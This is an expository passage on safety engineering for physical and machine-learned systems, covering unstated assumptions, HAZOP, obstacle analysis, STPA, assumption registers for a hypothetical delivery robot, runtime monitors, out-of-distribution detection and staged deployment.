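Even specialists who prove safety mathematically leave some assumptions unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on computer-controlled physical systems and gave each assumption at least one label. More than half of the labels (53.8 percent) concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5 percent concerned sensors or the software that interprets their readings. Since many of the guarantees depend on good measurements, Li and colleagues suspect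 that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

Li and colleagues praise one paper for fully stating its sensing assumption, that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. A program can count missing measurements, so engineers can check this assumption during operation. Li and colleagues excluded from their survey statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could show them to be false.

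### Guide words and negated assumptions

Suppose a company is designing a robot that carries parcels along pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, the engineers would go through the robot's functions with people who know the streets, applying guide words to each one. For the function "brake when someone steps in front", "no" means the robot does not brake, "late" means it brakes too late, and "less" means it brakes too weakly. For each deviation, the team would record possible causes, possible harm and any safeguard already in the design. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues use similar guide words for cars, then combine each fault with situations from a standard list, such as parking or motorway driving.

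The guide words identify a deviation, but participants have to suggest its causes from their own knowledge. A mechanic may attribute weak braking to worn pads, and a street cleaner may think of wet leaves. HAZOP is therefore a good way to find conditions that people outside the design team already know about, as long as those people are invited. CV-HAZOP, a 900-item checklist for cameras, is one way to preserve such knowledge for later teams.

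In *obstacle analysis*, which the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde helped to develop, engineers take a statement about the world that their design relies on, negate it, and look for circumstances in which the negation is true. The robot's design relies on the statement "when the wheels stop turning, the robot stops". The negation is "the wheels stop turning but the robot keeps moving", and engineers can quickly think of ice, wet leaves and steep slopes as circumstances where this would happen. They can then change the design so that it no longer needs the statement, prepare for cases where the statement is false, or accept the risk and record why.

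Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues add negated assumptions to a fault tree, which can greatly change the calculated hazard rate. Their example is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead in its lane. The hazard is that it slows the car without reason. A conventional tree, which covers equipment faults, gives 2.04 such events per million hours. The new tree adds two negated assumptions: the system misjudges which lane its own car is in, or which lane a vehicle ahead is in. On a bend, for instance, two cars near the same road marking can seem to be in the same lane when they are not. The total rises to 202 per million hours, and the two negated assumptions account for 99 percent of it.

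However, one of the researchers estimated all the rates from experience in the car industry, including 100 events per million hours for each of the two assumptions. If each had been one per million hours, the total would have been about 4, only twice the conventional figure. The tree is still useful for identifying which estimates matter most, and the company could replace those with measurements from recorded drives on bends.

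Obstacle analysis fails if nobody has written down the statement to negate. In the Warsaw case, negating "an aircraft that has landed signals it almost at once" would have led the designers to ask how a landed aircraft could fail to do so, but they may never have put the assumption into words.

### STPA

Leveson's STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) helps with this by deriving questions from the way a system is controlled. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, with the instructions each controller gives and the information it gets back. For every instruction, they ask whether it could be dangerous in one of four ways:

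- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is unsafe.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, the analysts look for why each of these could happen, such as a controller acting on an incorrect model of the system. For the A320's thrust reversers, they would ask how the reversers could stay shut on the runway, and then how the computer could be wrong about whether the aircraft had landed. STPA gives the analysts a specific question to ask a pilot, but they would still need to learn from someone that a fast, banked landing can keep weight off one leg of the landing gear.

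In their handbook for STPA users, Leveson and Thomas (2018) write that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods such as HAZOP found, found many others, and cost much less. They also report that in some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only STPA found the cause. Such a test is valuable because the analysts can't rely on hindsight. However, the handbook gives no numbers for these comparisons, and Leveson developed STPA herself.

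*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart analysed a train's door controls, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but STPA took beginners longer. The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to understand and use did not differ significantly, although an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

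The extra time conflicts with the handbook's claim of lower cost, though experienced analysts may work faster. The number of requirements is also an imperfect measure, because a long list may contain mostly minor or obvious points. A better experiment would give each team a design with a known hidden assumption and count how many teams found it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not test HAZOP, so their results cannot show whether STPA is better than guide words.

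Leveson describes how Ioannis Dokas and colleagues applied an extension of STPA to a working drinking-water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, of which staff were already using only six. The plant added 14 of the signs to its safety system, but Leveson does not report whether any of them later gave warning of a fault.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to machine-learned systems and describes another group's adaptation of HAZOP to them. It calls STPA "arguably more effective" for such complex systems, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

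### Keeping assumptions under review

An assumption that was true when engineers recorded it may later become false. Leveson helped to certify TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend, and she documented the assumptions behind it. TCAS had to work with up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, on the assumption that traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Engineers could therefore tell when the assumption would need rechecking, and which calculations to redo if traffic grew faster than expected.

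Other assumptions concerned people. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. The safety arrangements assumed that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines trained pilots to follow the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) if it contradicted the controller. Leveson writes that the control centre had for some time had fewer than two controllers on duty at night, and that the airline had not trained its pilots to follow TCAS in this way for a long time. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible was not doing it.

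Leveson's programme for preventing this borrows from a method that RAND developed to help the US Army with long-term planning. It has four parts:

- **Shaping actions** keep an assumption true. For example, a drying agent in a tank keeps out the moisture that would corrode it.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for the assumption to fail.
- **Signposts** are foreseeable changes, such as new construction, at which engineers have agreed to review the safety measures.
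- **Assumption checking** means watching during operation whether the assumptions still hold, including for changes that nobody planned.

Each warning sign needs a stated assumption, a method and time for checking it, and an action to take if the assumption has failed. Leveson wants organisations to agree on the action beforehand because people tend to explain away bad news. She also suggests giving responsibility to someone outside the project, who is under less pressure to keep it on schedule.

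For the delivery robot, a complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Pavements are dry enough for the robot to stop from 1.5 m/s within 0.5 m. |
| Reason | The robot may begin to brake when a person is only 0.6 m away. It needs 0.49 m on dry paving but about 0.87 m on wet leaves. |
| Sign of failure | A stop takes more than 0.5 m, or the wheel speed and the robot's measured motion differ by more than 10 percent during braking. The robot checks this at every stop. |
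| Response | The robot slows to 1 m/s for the rest of the trip. After three such events in a district in one day, staff apply the limit to every robot there. Robots stay indoors when ice is possible. |
| Owner | The head of safety, who does not report to the delivery manager, reviews the log weekly and before service begins in a new city. |

The stopping distances come from d = vt + v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, t is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the friction coefficient, which is 0.6 for dry paving and 0.2 for wet leaves. At 1 m/s the robot needs about 0.45 m to stop on wet leaves, so the lower limit is enough. On ice, where μ is 0.05, it would need 1.22 m at the same speed, which is why the response keeps it indoors.

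Slowing down is a hedging action, and the start of service in a new city is a signpost. The company could add tyres with better grip as a shaping action. The check measures grip instead of rain, so it also covers spilled oil and other slippery surfaces that nobody listed. The check compares two measurements because a wheel locked on ice gives the same reading as the wheel of a stopped robot. But the robot detects the problem only when it brakes, perhaps for a child. Brief test braking when nobody is nearby would give earlier warning.

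### Whether an assumption can fail

Leveson uses her plausibility test, rather than an estimate of likelihood, to decide which assumptions go into the register. Designers of a new system rarely have the data to estimate likelihood. They also tend to make the estimate before anyone has studied how the hazard could arise, and a hazard they judge improbable may receive no further analysis.

Leveson argues that the register can stay short enough to use, even though almost any assumption could fail. Engineers already consider most of these assumptions during design, she says, and only need to record them. Shaping and hedging actions deal with many of them, and staff then only need to check occasionally that those actions still work. When she and her colleagues analysed NASA's new safety organisation after the Columbia accident, they listed 250 risks, most of which did not need continual assessment.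 She compares this with the shuttle programme's 600 monthly measures, although those did not help to predict the loss of Columbia.

False alarms also limit how many assumptions staff can watch. If staff checked 250 assumptions a month and each check had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, they would investigate two or three false alarms. At 10 percent they would face 25, and would probably start to ignore the alarms.

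A team with too many recorded assumptions has to prioritise them. Leveson ranks them by the severity of the hazard, but severity alone could put an unlikely catastrophe ahead of a pavement that is wet every week, so the team seems to need to judge likelihood too. Her approach still has the advantage that the team makes this judgement after recording the assumption, so a later reader can challenge it.

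### Computing what a controller needs

If engineers can describe most of a system precisely, a computer can work out what the rest has to do. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From camera images, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then orders a left turn, a right turn or straight ahead. Nobody can prove that the network will be right for every image, so the researchers calculated which of its errors the system could tolerate:

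1. They described the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states. The coarsest version has three positions and three headings.
2. They allowed the network to produce any output at all, and marked as errors all states in which the aircraft was more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course.
3. The computer worked backwards from the errors to find every sequence of outputs that could lead to one.
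4. The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption*. The aircraft is safe if the network's outputs follow one of them, and no less demanding condition would guarantee this.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The network can make any number of errors as long as the resulting command is still to go straight. But if an error causes a right turn, the next output has to cause a left turn, because in the coarse model any other command would put the aircraft in an error state.

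The calculation is practical for a system of this size. The coarsest model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and the resulting assumption had seven. With 303 possible network outputs, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. A laptop finished that calculation in 82 seconds. Much larger systems could still be too large for the method, because the number of states grows quickly.

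Engineers can then use the assumption as a monitor that halts the system when the network's outputs leave the permitted sequences. The monitor receives the network's estimates but not the aircraft's true position, so it also has to reject some harmless sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues took the network's error rates from 11,108 images and found that the probability of a halt approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network. With the error rates in their sample code, an aircraft that starts straight and centred has about an 8 percent chance of a halt within two readings. This figure comes from the coarsest model, so it is a poor guide to a real aircraft, but it illustrates how enforcing a strict guarantee can interrupt taxiing.

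The guarantee also depends on the first step's description of the aircraft. If the taxiway is icy and the aircraft slides when the controller orders a turn, the calculation is correct only for W′, the world the designers assumed. The method therefore replaces an assumption about a network that nobody fully understands with assumptions about tyres and steering, which engineers can state and test.

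*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to turn requirements and test results into candidate rules for monitors. It adds that such rules do not by themselves make a system safe in operation. Engineers still have to show that the monitor works and that the system responds sensibly to its alarms.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

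A light meter of the kind AMLAS recommends checks one named condition. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to catch conditions nobody named. It compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks too different.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three situations in which such an alarm would be useful. Their example is a system that reads traffic signs for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but may appear too seldom in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data did contain. Detectors can support a safety argument at several stages:

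| Stage | What a detector can contribute |
|---|---|
| Specification | A measurable requirement, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection |
| Data collection | Evidence that the data cover the intended domain, and a search for gaps and wrong labels |
| Training and testing | Regions where the model is unreliable, so that developers can collect more data or narrow the domain |
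| Operation | Alarms that call a human or start a fallback, and signs of gradual change that require retraining and a revised safety case |

Results for these detectors vary. Hodge and colleagues describe one that identified unfamiliar images closely resembling familiar ones with more than 90 percent accuracy, but it needed the names of the unfamiliar classes, so someone had to anticipate those classes. Another study found that no detector was best on every dataset and model, though one of the simplest, which uses only the model's highest confidence score, did best overall. In a test of 20 detectors, errors in the training labels clearly reduced the detectors' performance. A developer can't assume that a good published score will carry over to a new system.

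A good score for detecting unfamiliar scenes would not make a system safe, and Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. Many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, and a familiar one can be dangerous. Suppose a car's detector checks ten images a second, catches 99 percent of unfamiliar ones and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. If one image in 100,000 is unfamiliar, the car will meet one about every three hours but will have 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would help less than one might expect, because consecutive images are so similar that false alarms also come in runs.

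No amount of training will help a detector with a condition that leaves no trace in its sensor data. The detector's answer depends only on the reading, x. If x has the same distribution on black ice as on a dry road, then

Pr(alarm | ice) = Pr(alarm | dry road)

The detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so it will flag 1 percent of images of ice purely by chance. The remedy is another source of information, such as a temperature sensor or test braking by the robot.

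Hodge and colleagues also describe a less absolute problem, in which an unfamiliar object has a similar texture or shape to a familiar one. The image may show the difference, so a better detector might find it.

### Release in stages and reports from use

Even together, these methods will miss some conditions, so it makes sense to encounter those first on a small scale. The company could begin with ten robots on a few quiet streets and expand only if all goes well. It could also go back a stage after a failure, much as Waymo did when it withdrew its cars from freeways.

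The rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/n after n trips without an injury, gives an idea of how fast to expand. If the next stage has k times as many trips, the expected number of injuries at that limit is

kn × 3/n = 3k

The result does not depend on n. After a clean first stage, a company that expands tenfold can't rule out a rate that would cause 30 injuries in the second stage, while one that only doubles its trips can't rule out a rate that would cause six. The true rate may be far lower, but these figures are a reason to expand in small steps and to choose a design whose first failure is likely to be mild, such as a light, slow robot. A summer without injuries provides no evidence about ice, so each stage should last until the robots have completed a set number of trips and met particular conditions, such as the first frost.

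Reporting duties can spread what one operator learns to others. A duty to report defects, such as the one behind NHTSA's recall reports, may take effect quite late, as it did with Waymo's gates and chains. A duty to report incidents, including near misses, would usually take effect sooner. But the report has to contain the right facts, and the Denpasar captain's report did not. A better form would ask what the crew had to do to keep the system safe. An engineer could then check the answer against the register and add any missing assumption.

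Publishing a report doesn't ensure that other manufacturers or operators act on it. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots increased engine power, expecting reverse thrust, but the aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment. By then, the report on the Warsaw accident had been public for 18 years. A regulator could make such reports more effective by requiring manufacturers of similar systems to state whether their systems rely on the same assumption.

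### Listing conditions or designing for surprise

Engineers with a limited budget have to decide how much to spend on finding more conditions and how much on preparing for ones they will never find. The main argument for listing conditions is that engineers can give each one a test, a limit and an owner. Many of the conditions behind past accidents were also on record somewhere, like the duplicate waypoint codes in the UK.

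A list of rare conditions can grow for years without covering much of the remaining risk if there are very many of them. In Koopman's hypothetical example, fixing the problems found in a billion miles of driving made a car only 1 percent safer. Containment, such as the steel box around the 787's new battery, can also protect against causes that nobody listed. Leveson writes that it was reasonable to build a sea wall for the likely waves at the Fukushima nuclear plant, but that the designers could also have ensured that a breach would not cut off all power.

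One approach needs a list of causes, and the other needs a list of harms. The robot might lose its grip for hundreds of reasons, but it can hurt someone in far fewer ways: by running into a person, rolling into the road or blocking somebody's path. Engineers can prepare for each of these harms without a complete list of causes, and they can test the response by triggering it directly. They still need to study the causes, because one of them might also disable the protection.

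According to Leveson and Thomas, the Boeing 787 had a system to remove smoke if a battery failed, but the battery failure also shut down the unit that powered the system. The valves could not move, so the system could not direct the smoke out of the aircraft effectively. A backup therefore needs to be independent of the main system in its power supply and sensors as well as its software. The backups on Ariane 5 and in the UK's flight-plan system clearly lacked this independence because they were identical to the main systems.

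Designers of machine-learned systems often pair the learned component with a simpler safety monitor that they can verify. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of such monitors a major bottleneck. For example, a simple obstacle detector may stop a car for objects that the learned component correctly recognises as harmless. Designers usually don't let the monitor use the learned component's outputs, because an error in them could then affect the monitor too. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which the monitor can use these outputs without losing its formal safety guarantee, and report that this improves performance. Engineers who adopt this design have to add those conditions to their register of assumptions.

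The usual response to a surprise is a *safe stop*, in which the system halts in a state that its designers consider harmless. This is reasonable for a pavement robot, but an airliner can't stop in flight. Even on the ground, a safe stop can be the wrong response, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Leveson and Thomas give a milder example from Washington State, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ship's movement disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

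Frequent stops can also do more harm than the surprises they guard against. Suppose a fraction p of alarms is genuine, carrying on after a genuine alarm injures someone with probability h, and stopping injures someone with probability s. Stopping is safer only if

s < p × h

If one alarm in 1,000 is genuine and h is one in 10, stopping has to injure people less than once in every 10,000 stops. A robot that halts in the dark where people can trip over it might not meet that standard.

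The robot's safe stop therefore needs its own entries in the register. The robot's designers assume that the brakes will hold on a slope, that pedestrians will notice the robot, that somebody will come to collect it, and that it will not stop halfway across a road.
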